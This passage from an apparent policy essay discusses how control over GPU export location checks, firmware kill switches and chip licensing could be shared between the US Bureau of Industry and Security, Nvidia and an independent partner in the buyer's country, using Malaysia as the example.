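Limits would be more believable if someone other than Nvidia and the US government could learn of a change in advance or block it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that private auditors accredited by BIS could carry out several kinds of check, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor whose business depended on BIS might not resist the agency for long, and a US company would have to obey US court orders in any case.

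A partner in the buyer's own country would be more independent. In Malaysia, for example, a local university and a US-approved company could each run landmarks. BIS would accept a chip as compliant only if the company's landmarks confirmed its location, so a local operator couldn't cover for smugglers. Both operators would briefly keep the raw times, so the owner could dispute a failure using records that BIS didn't control. BIS would receive only the verdict. If an official asked for more, the university would know and could tell the Malaysian government.

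This would give a buyer good reason to believe that the location data was staying within its limits. It would reassure buyers less about kill switches, because those depend on who signs the GPU's main firmware. Nvidia is unlikely to give a foreign organization a veto over that firmware. It might accept a second signature on a separate location device, along with a public log of updates to the GPU.

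If the United States later required chips to have licenses to run, sharing control of the licensing could limit its power over them. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which chips on the owner's side approve the licenses while the other party watches. In that arrangement, the United States would see which chips were running but couldn't turn them off.

Such an arrangement would not stop BIS from refusing the next export license or tightening the rules on renting. It would also involve a second government with its own plans for the data. Malaysia, for example, might use location results for taxation or for planning its electricity grid.
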